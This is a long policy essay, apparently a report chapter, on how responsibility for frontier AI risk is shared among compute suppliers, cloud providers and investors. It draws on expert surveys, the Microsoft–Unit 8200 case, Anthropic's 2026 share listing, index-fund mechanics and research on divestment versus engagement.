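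*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By these standards, a cloud company that builds data centres for a single laboratory and owns part of it bears the most responsibility of any supplier. Nvidia contributes as much or more, but it often sells through intermediaries and cannot switch off what it has sold. TSMC and ASML are the hardest to replace but know the least about how their products are used. Their responsibility is mostly for how fast the whole industry grows, which they could probably influence only by supplying less to everybody.

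### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who should deal with the risks of AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. A total of 214 experts completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

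For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of party from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- obligation, or how far the party should lead efforts to address the risk
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm

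The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median ratings of 4 or 5 for responsibility for nearly every risk, and did the same for governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave AI users and affected members of the public moderate ratings at most, although they thought these groups were the most vulnerable to harm. They considered infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power or data, the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe these providers' responsibility as "comparatively low" in one passage, but elsewhere as "moderate to high" across many risks.

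Both descriptions are accurate, because the ratings varied widely between risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives the averages. Infrastructure providers scored about 4.8 for environmental harm, unsurprisingly, since they run the data centres, and 4.4 for weaknesses in the security of AI systems. They scored only about 3 for AI that pursues its own goals and for reckless competition between developers, the two risks closest to the feared catastrophe. They scored 2.4 for discrimination.

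None of these ratings measures blame. Governments scored highly although they train hardly any of the models, much as a fire brigade has a great deal of responsibility for fires it did not start. Causal influence is the only one of the three parts that resembles complicity, and the experts gave a single rating for all three. A cloud company could therefore be seriously to blame for supplying a reckless laboratory and still receive a low score, because the experts thought the developer was better placed to fix the problem.

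The category is also very broad. It groups companies that sell training data with those that rent out accelerators, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two carry different responsibility. The panel may have been unusually worried about AI, since some members nominated themselves. More data would not necessarily settle what suppliers owe. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as how much weight to give remote causes compared with close ones.

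The experts disagreed in their written comments on discrimination. One compared AI to a knife, whose maker should not be blamed for stabbings, and could not see how to hold an infrastructure provider responsible for anything without giving up privacy. Another pointed out that cloud companies decide which models and checking tools are available and at what price, and that many developers switch on the provider's bias detector and trust it. The second argument holds for cloud companies that supply such tools, but not for a company that only makes chips.

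Saeri and colleagues conclude that the main responsibility should stay with developers and governments, and that other parties should add further layers of protection. They also warn that both could fail together, because competing developers are tempted to cut corners and to press governments for weaker rules. Suppliers' checks would matter most in that situation, but suppliers profit from the same competition.

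### What suppliers acknowledge in public

The companion study examined what large companies say about AI in their annual reports and other public documents, most of which the researchers collected in early 2026. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised it as real or relevant, even if it described no response. Among the 100 largest listed companies, 25 were infrastructure providers, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. These 25 acknowledged an average of 4.7 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. Some of the 25 also develop general-purpose AI. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, so the rest of the 25 probably averaged fewer than 4.7.

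None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger of competitive racing, in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to get ahead of each other. The experts in the Delphi study had ranked it among the most severe risks. On average, they estimated that if nobody took new precautions, it had a 17 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These experts specialise in AI risk but do not have a record of accurate forecasting.

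This silence does not prove ignorance. Anyone who runs a chip company in 2026 has heard of the race between AI laboratories, and the company's lawyers may have advised against calling the race dangerous, because a public acknowledgement makes it harder to claim ignorance later. For example, 13 of the 25 infrastructure providers acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, so those 13 could hardly claim not to have known about that danger.

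American disclosure rules may explain some of the silence. Companies with securities registered in the United States must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, and harm to others counts only if it could cost the company money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to public debate or democracy. A race that doubles a chip maker's revenue does not threaten its investors in the short run, so these rules give the company little reason to mention the race.

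### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, together with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report Microsoft began a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

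Smith said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own records, including accounts, contracts and emails, and had not looked at the customer's content. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. So a cloud provider can learn something important about a customer without reading its files, which weakens the claim that any check would destroy privacy. A provider can also stop particular services and leave the rest running, as Microsoft did when it continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel.

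The case also shows that a provider may notice little by itself, since journalists with leaked documents discovered what Microsoft's first review had missed. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but may have done little to stop it. Ending its part still had some value if people are responsible for what they did and not only for what they could prevent.

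A cloud company examining a frontier laboratory would in some ways have an easier task than Microsoft did. It would know how many accelerators the laboratory was using and for how long, and it could often tell a large training run from ordinary use. But it could not tell from its records whether the laboratory had tested the model properly. Microsoft also only had to find out whether its customer had broken an existing rule, whereas a provider cannot enforce a rule against reckless training unless its contract contains one.

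### Checks, conditions, reports and refusals

Customer checks are the mildest measure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, as banks already must with their customers. Providers would also keep records, check what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some of their training runs, but the Biden administration left office without bringing the rule into force.

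Suppliers already screen buyers against sanctions and export controls because the law requires it. Some go further for particular products. Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to explain how they will use its facial recognition service before giving them access. Checks on frontier training need not burden ordinary customers, since only a small number of organisations can afford to train frontier models, and suppliers already know which ones.

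A supplier could also put safety conditions into its contracts. It might require a laboratory to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, admit outside evaluators and share the results in confidence. Suppliers have the most bargaining power when chips are scarce, but a laboratory with three suppliers can give its business to the least demanding. Amazon, Google and Microsoft promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for frontier AI. The frameworks cover the companies' own models, and none of the three is publicly known to demand the same of every laboratory that rents its computers.

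A chip designer finds it harder to enforce conditions once it has sold the chips. Some American politicians want accelerators to report their location or allow remote disabling. Nvidia rejected "kill switches" in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is reasonable, since a hidden off-switch in most of the world's accelerators would itself be dangerous. Later that year Nvidia developed opt-in software that can help locate its chips, but a supplier that knows where a chip is still does not know what it is being used to train.

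Incident reporting would help suppliers and governments learn what the laboratories know. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that provide or use AI systems had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents in their sample. Some laws now require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. But Saeri and colleagues note that in most places other large companies have no confidential channel for reporting AI incidents, except under existing rules in areas like cybersecurity. A cloud company that saw a customer's agents attack someone else's servers could warn the victim and the police, but it might have no AI regulator to tell. Without any new law, it could at least require customers to report incidents to it promptly.

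Refusing service is the most drastic measure, and cloud companies have used it. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it had not removed posts that encouraged violence. Parler returned with another host after about a month offline. A frontier laboratory would find it harder to move, because few companies have hundreds of thousands of spare accelerators. But Amazon, which had no stake in Parler, owns part of its largest AI customer, and no major supplier is publicly known to have turned away a laboratory because its safety work was poor.

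Before refusing to supply a laboratory, a chip maker or cloud provider can ask for its test results, make sharing them a condition of the next contract, and hold back extra capacity if the laboratory will not provide them. Each step costs the supplier less than ending the relationship and leaves it with some influence. But asking also makes it harder for a supplier to stay uninvolved, because it would then know the results.

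## Do venture backers and index-fund investors share responsibility for AI risk?

Laboratories pay for computing power partly with investors' money. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within a year. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its plans depend on people who expect it to earn far more later.

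### New money and second-hand shares

A company receives money from investors only when it sells new shares (the primary market). When existing owners sell their shares to other investors (the secondary market), the company gets nothing.

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 involved both venture backers and index-fund investors. The first buyers paid $83 a share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares were new and brought the company roughly $79.4 billion. Earlier shareholders sold the other 24 million and kept the proceeds. Trading then opened at $111.50, and anyone who bought at that price paid another investor rather than Anthropic.

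The first buyers' money increased what Anthropic could spend, but even they did not pay for any particular training run. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it would have trained its next model without any one buyer's money.

Second-hand buyers help a company less directly. Few people would buy new shares if they could never sell them, and a higher share price lets a company raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares. To raise $80 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 960 million new shares at $83 but only about 720 million at $111.50. However, the company gains only from the change in price that a purchase causes, and someone who spends $1,000 on second-hand shares hardly changes the price.

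If financing were all that mattered, someone who bought new shares years ago and has since sold them would be more responsible for what a laboratory does today than its present owners. That may be half right, because the former owner contributed more, but the present owners are the only shareholders who can still influence the company's conduct.

### Early and late backers

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He knew the possible danger well. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, had already profiled him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most to address it. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and that Tallinn was "of two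 minds" about investing. When it announced the round, Anthropic said it would do research to make AI systems safer and more reliable.

Tallinn seems to have wanted a safer AI laboratory rather than faster AI development, so he scores low on Lepora and Goodin's measure of shared purpose. But he contributed a great deal, because a company that has not yet started depends on its first backers more than an established company depends on anyone.

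In an online exchange, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early backer argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that ordinary venture funds would probably have financed Anthropic from the start. The other participant replies that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without its first investors, and asks whether the safety work they paid for made up for the extra competition. If venture funds would have financed the company anyway, the early backers cannot claim credit for creating a safety-minded laboratory, only for making it more careful than it would have been with other investors.

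An early investor can often influence how a company handles safety, especially with a seat on the board. A director can ask for safety results, question the chief executive and vote to replace him. Investors usually have the most power before they first invest, when the founders need the money and have not yet settled how the company will work.

A late-stage fund brings more money but is easier to replace. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares for between $70 and $78 each, and demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares at a higher price. One fund staying away would barely have affected the total. But late investors have had more warning of the risks. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions "public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods". On the day of the listing, Amodei named the loss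 of control over powerful AI as a risk and promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe.

An investor who picks individual stocks may supply a company with new money by buying shares in its offering, or may buy them second-hand from other investors. Anthropic reserved up to 20 per cent of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If they bought the full 20 per cent, they supplied about $16 billion. Unlike savers in index funds, these investors chose Anthropic specifically.

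| Investor | Contributes | Is likely to know | Intends | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding investor with a board seat | The money that starts the company | The founders' plans and, later, the safety results | This company's success, perhaps as a safer rival | Whether and on what terms to invest, and a vote on who runs it |
| Late-stage fund | Money for computing power | Public warnings and what managers disclose | A high return from this company | Whether to invest, with others ready to replace it |
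| Active stock picker | New money in an offering, otherwise slight support for the price | What the company publishes | A return from this company | Whether to own the shares, and a few votes |
| Index-fund manager | Steady demand and a large block of votes | As much as the stock picker, if it looks | To match the index cheaply | How to vote and which indices to offer |
| Saver | Almost nothing | Often not even that she owns the company | A pension | Whether to use the fund at all |

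### How laboratories enter index funds

Index-fund investors were heavily exposed to AI before any frontier laboratory listed its shares. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI, listed in June 2026 and joined the Nasdaq-100 index in July. ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) notes that joining the index could put the company's shares in many retirement portfolios. OpenAI was still privately held in autumn 2026.

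Lee (2026), in *SpaceX set to get weighting boost in Nasdaq 100 after index rebalance*, reports that Nasdaq let large newly listed companies join the Nasdaq 100 sooner and dropped a requirement that at least 10 per cent of a company's shares be publicly tradable. Anthropic could become eligible in December 2026, after 15 trading days.

According to Reporter.gr's *SpaceX*, when a new company enters the index, Nasdaq counts either all of its shares or three times the number that trade freely, whichever is lower. Anthropic sold roughly 7 per cent of its shares in the offering. If only those traded freely, Nasdaq would count about a fifth of the company, and more as earlier owners became free to sell.

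SpaceX's weight was due to rise in this way in September, from about 1.28 to 2.82 per cent of the index. A saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index would then own $282 of SpaceX instead of $128, without having decided to buy more. Analysts quoted in Business Today's *SpaceX weight in Nasdaq 100 to jump to 2.82%* expected index funds to buy between $15.5 billion and $22 billion of the shares. The funds would buy them from other shareholders, so SpaceX, an AI developer, would not receive the money. The funds would also have to sell some of their other holdings, which include Nvidia and Microsoft, to make room.

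### The case against passive holders

An index-fund investor profits if competition between AI laboratories raises the value of her fund. Lawford-Smith, writing about consumers and unjust working conditions, treats benefiting from an injustice as a possible source of responsibility separate from complicity in it. But benefit alone is weak evidence of complicity, just as a glazier's extra earnings after a riot are weak evidence that he took part in it.

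Passive holders also hand their votes to a fund manager, who usually supports the company's directors. Some philosophers think that this kind of delegation implicates shareholders more than their money does. On their view, a company's founders authorise its directors to act for them, and anyone who later buys shares, even second-hand, takes over the founders' position. A lender is only a party to a contract, so she is less implicated than a shareholder who put in the same amount.

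This argument is stronger for an ordinary company than for Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust elects four of its seven directors. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they had hardly any authority to hand over.

Finally, steady demand from index funds could keep AI companies' share prices artificially high. The Sunrise Project's *The Passives Problem* (2019), a report by climate campaigners, argues that index funds can do this for coal and oil companies by automatically directing new money to them. An economics paper, *Index Funds Asset Prices and the Welfare of Investors* (2023), presents a model in which index funds are large enough to affect prices. The model does not show how large the effect is for any real company, and the effect of one saver must be minute.

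### The case for passive holders

As Smith argued against Kutz, people who buy index funds participate in the stock market, not in particular companies. An index-fund investor invests in Anthropic along with supermarkets and railways, and would be just as happy if her gains came from the railways. Her effect on any AI lab's budget is negligible even compared with a subscriber's.

One could argue that index-fund investors share responsibility because they chose not to select the companies they own. An investor who bought an index fund to avoid knowing what she owned would be wilfully blind, but most people buy one because the fees are low and advisers recommend it.

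Together these points seem enough to clear the typical saver of blameworthy complicity. They don't clear a saver who has read about the danger and has an equally cheap alternative but never considers it. Even she is only slightly at fault, and for neglecting an easy step rather than for supporting a race.

### Do votes make the manager responsible?

The manager of an index fund cannot claim ignorance or insignificance as easily as the fund's investors can. It employs people to study the companies it invests in, meets their executives and casts votes on behalf of millions of savers. It cannot sell its Anthropic shares while Anthropic is in the index, but it can vote against a director, and it chose to offer a fund that follows that index.

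Voting power makes the manager responsible for how it votes, but not for everything the company does. If it votes for directors who ignored a safety failure, it has helped to keep them in office, but if it votes against them and loses, it has done what it could. The manager owes more than the saver, even though the money it invests is hers, because, as Gardner points out, people differ in how well placed they are to prevent a wrong. At Anthropic the manager is badly placed too, because the founders can outvote it. Its votes count for more at suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

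Some managers return part of this power to their clients. Trellis' *Are passive index funds sustainable* describes a plan by the asset manager BlackRock to let institutions vote the shares behind about 40 per cent of its $4.8 trillion in index equity assets. A pension fund that accepts the offer takes on responsibility along with the votes, while one that declines can no longer claim that it was not given a choice.

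### Universal ownership

*The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), by James Hawley and Andrew Williams, offers the manager a financial reason for caution, in addition to the moral ones above. It describes large pension funds as universal owners, investors so widely diversified that they own a slice of the whole economy. If a factory poisons a river, its shareholders may profit, but a universal owner also holds shares in the fishing company downstream and loses money on them.

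Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applies the idea to climate change. She argues that an investor should want a company to stop harming others if the investor's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit. She imagines that BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent and that both share prices fall by a fifth, losing BlackRock $6.3 billion. Going by an economic model of the climate, BlackRock would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio and come out $3.4 billion ahead. Condon says that this example simplifies the real trade-offs.

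The same calculation works for a limited AI disaster. Suppose that a laboratory would gain $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 10 per cent chance of a cyberattack that costs other listed companies $500 billion. Their expected loss is $50 billion. If the laboratory would not have to compensate them, its own shareholders have a financial reason to go ahead. An investor with 5 per cent of every company, including the laboratory, sees it differently:

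5% × ($20 billion − $50 billion) = −$1.5 billion

This investor has a reason to oppose the release even if it cares only about money. It also owns stakes in both laboratories, so it gains little when one takes customers from the other and has less reason than either laboratory's founders to care who wins.

In practice, index funds can rarely overrule a controlling shareholder, and most companies in the world have one, as Dharmapala and Khanna (2023) point out in *Controlling Externalities*. In the 25 large technology-focused companies they studied, controllers typically kept between half and nearly all of their wealth in the company they controlled. For the controllers of Amazon and Facebook, it was over 90 per cent. Someone with so much of her wealth in one company loses little when that company damages others. Anthropic's founders are probably in a similar position, although they may have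 moral reasons for restraint.

Fund managers also have many companies to follow and little time for each. Gilje and Gormley account for this inattention when they measure how much overlapping ownership changes executives' incentives, and find that the growth of indexing could even weaken executives' motives to consider other companies. Pressure on a listed company may also only move a harmful business to private owners, a concern UAO Fiduciary raises in a discussion aimed at large investors. Similarly, if index funds made Anthropic slow down, some of its customers might go to OpenAI.

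Delaware law does not require directors to help universal owners. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Facebook's parent company, Meta, sued its directors, accusing them of ignoring the harm the company did to the rest of its shareholders' portfolios. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his claim in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). The law firm Morris James (2024) summarises the ruling as saying that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of many others. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that a board may still take diversified shareholders' interests into account. Anthropic's board has more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

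Some public funds have acted like universal owners on climate change. In a reply to Condon, Andrus and Simpson of the Californian pension fund CalPERS describe using seats on regulators' advisory boards to push for mandatory climate-risk reporting. Public funds have said less about AI catastrophe. Norway's sovereign wealth fund published its expectations for responsible AI in 2023, and in 2025 it tested a scenario in which an AI boom collapsed and the fund lost about a third of its value. That test addressed the danger of overpriced shares rather than uncontrollable machines.

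### When the whole portfolio is at stake

A catastrophe that destroyed the economy would wipe out every investment at once, which gives universal owners more reason to fear it than someone who owns only a laboratory. But on a purely financial calculation, a portfolio can lose no more than its own value, and a large enough potential gain can justify a considerable chance of that loss.

Suppose that AI companies make up a third of an index and that a race would raise their value by 60 per cent without affecting the others. The portfolio would then gain 20 per cent. If the race also brings a probability *p* of losing everything, an investor who wants only the highest expected value breaks even when:

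(1 − *p*) × 1.2 = 1

The answer is one in six, the odds of Russian roulette. An investor who owned only the AI companies would accept odds of up to 37.5 per cent, so diversification does make a difference. It makes more of a difference if the race harms the other companies in the index, for instance by taking their customers:

| Effect of the race on other companies | Effect on the whole portfolio | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
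|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | 16.7% |
| −15% | +10% | 9.1% |
| −30% | None | 0% |

If AI gains dominate the index, universal ownership can give investors a reason to support racing to build AI. A cautious investor would want more than favourable odds, since people do not usually stake everything they own on a favourable bet. But the more an index depends on AI, the more its owners stand to lose from a slowdown. Share prices may not reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings from betting on it.

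Condon observes that asset owners care about a harm only as far as it affects their portfolios. This may still lead them in a useful direction on oil companies and the climate, but it leaves out nearly everything that matters about extinction, including the lives of people who own no shares. A saver would surely refuse a one in six chance of death in return for a 20 per cent larger pension. A manager who votes for faster AI development because the expected return is higher is therefore not acting in the saver's interest, even if the manager has calculated the return correctly.

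## Should an investor sell, or stay and press for change?

An investor who thinks an AI company is taking unjustified risks can sell her shares, or keep them and try to change what the company does. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people react when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. People exit by leaving, as when a customer switches brands, and use voice by complaining, voting or organising to improve things from within. For shareholders, exit is divestment, which means selling or declining to buy a company's securities on ethical grounds, and voice is engagement, which includes votes, resolutions and private pressure.

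Hirschman thought that leaving could weaken the pressure for change from those who stay. When Nigerian businesses could send goods by lorry instead of on the state railway, those that cared most about good service switched first. They would also have complained loudest, and without them the railway, which could rely on public money, had little reason to improve. Shareholders who worry about AI might also weaken the pressure on a company by selling, because they would leave the votes to people who don't worry. But Hirschman also saw that managers pay more attention to someone who might leave.

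### Two reasons to sell

Some people divest to stop taking part in a wrong, and others to make the company behave better. Economists have mostly studied whether divestment changes companies. If it doesn't, an investor who sold to change a company has failed, but one who sold to stop taking part has still succeeded. In the same way, a man can have good reason to resign from a club that excludes Jews even if he doesn't expect the club to change its rules.

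Critics of divestment object that a sale only transfers the shares to someone else. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, add that the buyer probably cares less about the harm than the seller, who sold because of it. On this view, the sale reduces only the seller's own complicity.

An investor who sells her shares passes them to another owner, and how much this matters depends on what she could have done with them. A slaveholder who sells his slaves to a neighbour deserves no credit for ceasing to be a slaveholder, because he could have freed them. Someone with a few hundred shares in a company whose founders control the votes has no comparable power, so she gives up almost no influence by selling. The objection to selling is much stronger for a venture investor with a board seat, who may be handing a real chance to change the company to somebody who won't use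 it.

An investor who sells can still profit from the race. A share is worth roughly what buyers expect the company to earn, so if racing ahead will make a laboratory richer, she collects her part of those profits in advance. If she doesn't want to gain from the race, she has to give that money away. Selling also cannot undo an earlier contribution. Anthropic keeps the $83 it received for each new share in November 2026, whoever owns the share now.

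On a causal theory of complicity, investors who bought their shares from other shareholders have contributed almost nothing to the company's actions, so they have little contribution to end by selling. Selling to end their complicity makes more sense if owning shares means joining the company's project, as Kutz thinks, or authorising its directors to act on their behalf.

### Can selling make money dearer?

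If enough investors refuse to hold a share, its price must fall until others are willing to hold more of it. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. A data centre that would have been worth building at a cost of capital of 8 per cent may not be worth building at 9 per cent.

Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the size of this effect from three quantities: the fraction of capital whose owners avoid the targeted companies, the fraction of the economy those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. A textbook model with the same ingredients shows how they interact. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, their cost of capital rises by roughly:

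market risk premium × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s* / (1 − *s*)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds. If that premium is 6 per cent, the targeted companies make up a quarter of the market, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of other companies, then 2 per cent of capital avoiding them raises their cost of capital by about 0.004 percentage points.

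Berk and van Binsbergen also assume that socially conscious investors hold just under 2 per cent of the American market, and their own estimate of the effect is 0.44 basis points. On the $79.4 billion that Anthropic raised in its offering, that would be about $3.5 million a year. The effect is small because the two groups of shares move almost together, so other investors need little incentive to swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80 per cent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect.

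AI companies may be harder to swap for other investments. If they made up a third of the market and the correlation were only 0.7, the textbook model would give an effect of about 2 basis points. That is five times as large, but still unlikely to stop a company from building a data centre.

Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices changed little when companies entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund follows. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, disagree about the size of such effects. They argue that "sin stocks", such as tobacco shares, earn unusually high returns because some institutions refuse to hold them, and they find a substantial premium that also affects companies nobody has targeted. Companies pay more to raise capital when investors require higher returns, so this is evidence that avoiding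 shares can matter when the avoidance is widespread and lasting, though it doesn't show that tobacco companies made fewer cigarettes as a result.

Refusing to buy new shares withholds money directly, but Berk and van Binsbergen think this rarely affects a profitable project, because plenty of other investors will finance it. They see more promise in funding socially useful projects that would lose money and would otherwise not happen. An investor worried about AI might finance safety research that no laboratory expects to profit from.

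### South Africa and the political signal

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known case of divestment. About 150 educational institutions had sold shares by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. It also describes a study by the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan. They compared share prices around announcements, such as a pension fund's decision to divest, with the prices expected from movements in the wider market. They found no discernible effect on the value of American companies with South African operations. One explanation they offer is that the shares mostly moved to investors who cared less.

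Welch told the Daily Bruin (2014), a student newspaper, that even the restrictions Congress placed on trade with South Africa and bank lending to it in 1986 "seemed to have zero effect economically". Sam Appel, a student who campaigned for divestment from fossil fuels, heard Welch speak and replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one.

Appel has a point, because share prices don't measure whether a campaign changed people's minds. When a university debates whether to sell, its trustees have to take a public position, and so do politicians when students and journalists question them. Congress passed the 1986 sanctions over President Reagan's veto, which would have been unlikely without years of campaigning. But it is very hard to say how much of the pressure on Congress came from divestment, or how much the sanctions helped to end apartheid.

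Stigma could affect an AI laboratory by influencing people rather than share prices. An engineer might turn down a job that her university friends consider disreputable, and a legislator might find it easier to vote for safety rules. Selling quietly has no such effect, so an investor who wants to send a political signal has to announce the sale and give reasons. She also has to persuade people that the danger is real, which is harder with AI than with apartheid, because nobody doubted that apartheid existed.

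### When dearer money makes a company worse

Raising companies' cost of capital can also backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changes when their financing costs change. Lower financing costs hardly improved companies that were already clean, but higher costs made heavy polluters considerably worse. One explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, so a company short of cash keeps running its old equipment.

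According to Hartzmark and Shue, a 1 per cent change in the emissions of a heavily polluting ("brown") company matters more than a 100 per cent change at a typical green one. But many funds exclude a polluter even after it has made small, difficult cuts, so it gains little from making them.

This result may not carry over to AI. A polluter usually has to spend more to do less harm, whereas a laboratory can save a great deal of money by training fewer large models. If computing power is its main expense, more expensive capital could slow it down. But a laboratory short of money might dismiss its safety researchers first, because customers pay for better models, not for research they never see, and it could then become more harmful, like the polluter. The incentive problem carries over more easily, because an investor who excludes every AI company, whatever its safety record, gives none of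 them a reason to improve.

### When voice should beat exit

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) use a mathematical model to compare selling (exit) with staying and pressing for change (voice). In the model, companies harm outsiders, and some investors care about the social effects of their decisions. Voice produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everybody is significantly responsible.

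Slight concern for strangers can be enough to make a shareholder vote for a safety measure, but may not be enough to make her sell at a significant loss. Suppose a measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare outsiders $3 billion of expected harm. A shareholder owns a millionth of the company and values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of her own. If she votes as though her vote decides the matter, the measure costs her $1,000, but everyone else gains $2 billion on balance, which she values at $2 million, so she votes for it. If she sells her shares instead, she might at best prevent a millionth of the harm, or $3,000. She values that at $3, so she won't give up more than $3 to sell. To sacrifice more, she would have to care about strangers much more than most people do.

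If most investors are purely selfish, they vote the measure down. Exit is then more effective, since a minority can lower the share price slightly without winning a vote. Neither strategy generally leads to the best outcome, however. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the model, found that exit can even lead to a worse outcome than if everyone were selfish, because a person's incentives to join a boycott do not match what is good for society.

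The argument for staying and pressing for change assumes that shareholders can vote on the policy itself, that the company does what the majority wants, and that shareholders vote as if their own vote would decide the result. It also assumes that they roughly agree on how large the harm is. Investors in AI meet few of these conditions. They disagree about the danger, fund managers cast most savers' votes, and founders hold many of the votes that matter.

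If most people who buy AI shares want only the profits, selling works better than pressing for change in the model. But Berk and van Binsbergen's figures suggest that a company's finances hardly change when a small minority of investors sell. An investor in that minority should not expect much from either strategy, so her wish to stop taking part is a better reason to sell than the hope of changing the company.

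In practice, engagement works some of the time. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded, after a year and a half on average. Share prices tended to rise after a success and did not fall after a failure, so trying cost the shareholders little.

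However, the manager chose its own targets and decided what counted as success. A company can also grant many such requests with little effort, for instance by publishing a policy. Delaying a profitable model would demand much more of a laboratory, so the success rate for that request would probably be below 18 per cent.

### Resolutions about AI

American shareholders can put resolutions to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most resolutions only ask the board to act, usually by publishing a report, and the board may refuse even if a majority votes in favour. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, found that average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The number of these resolutions reached double digits for the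 first time in 2026.

Microsoft's shareholders rejected three resolutions on the risks of AI in December 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. They rejected several more a year later, for which Microsoft (2025) published exact figures. PRI, an investor network that the UN supports, tracks similar votes, as does the research firm Boardroom Alpha. These are some of the results:

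| Company and year | What the resolution asked for | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | An independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | PRI |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on risks from the use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | Glass Lewis |
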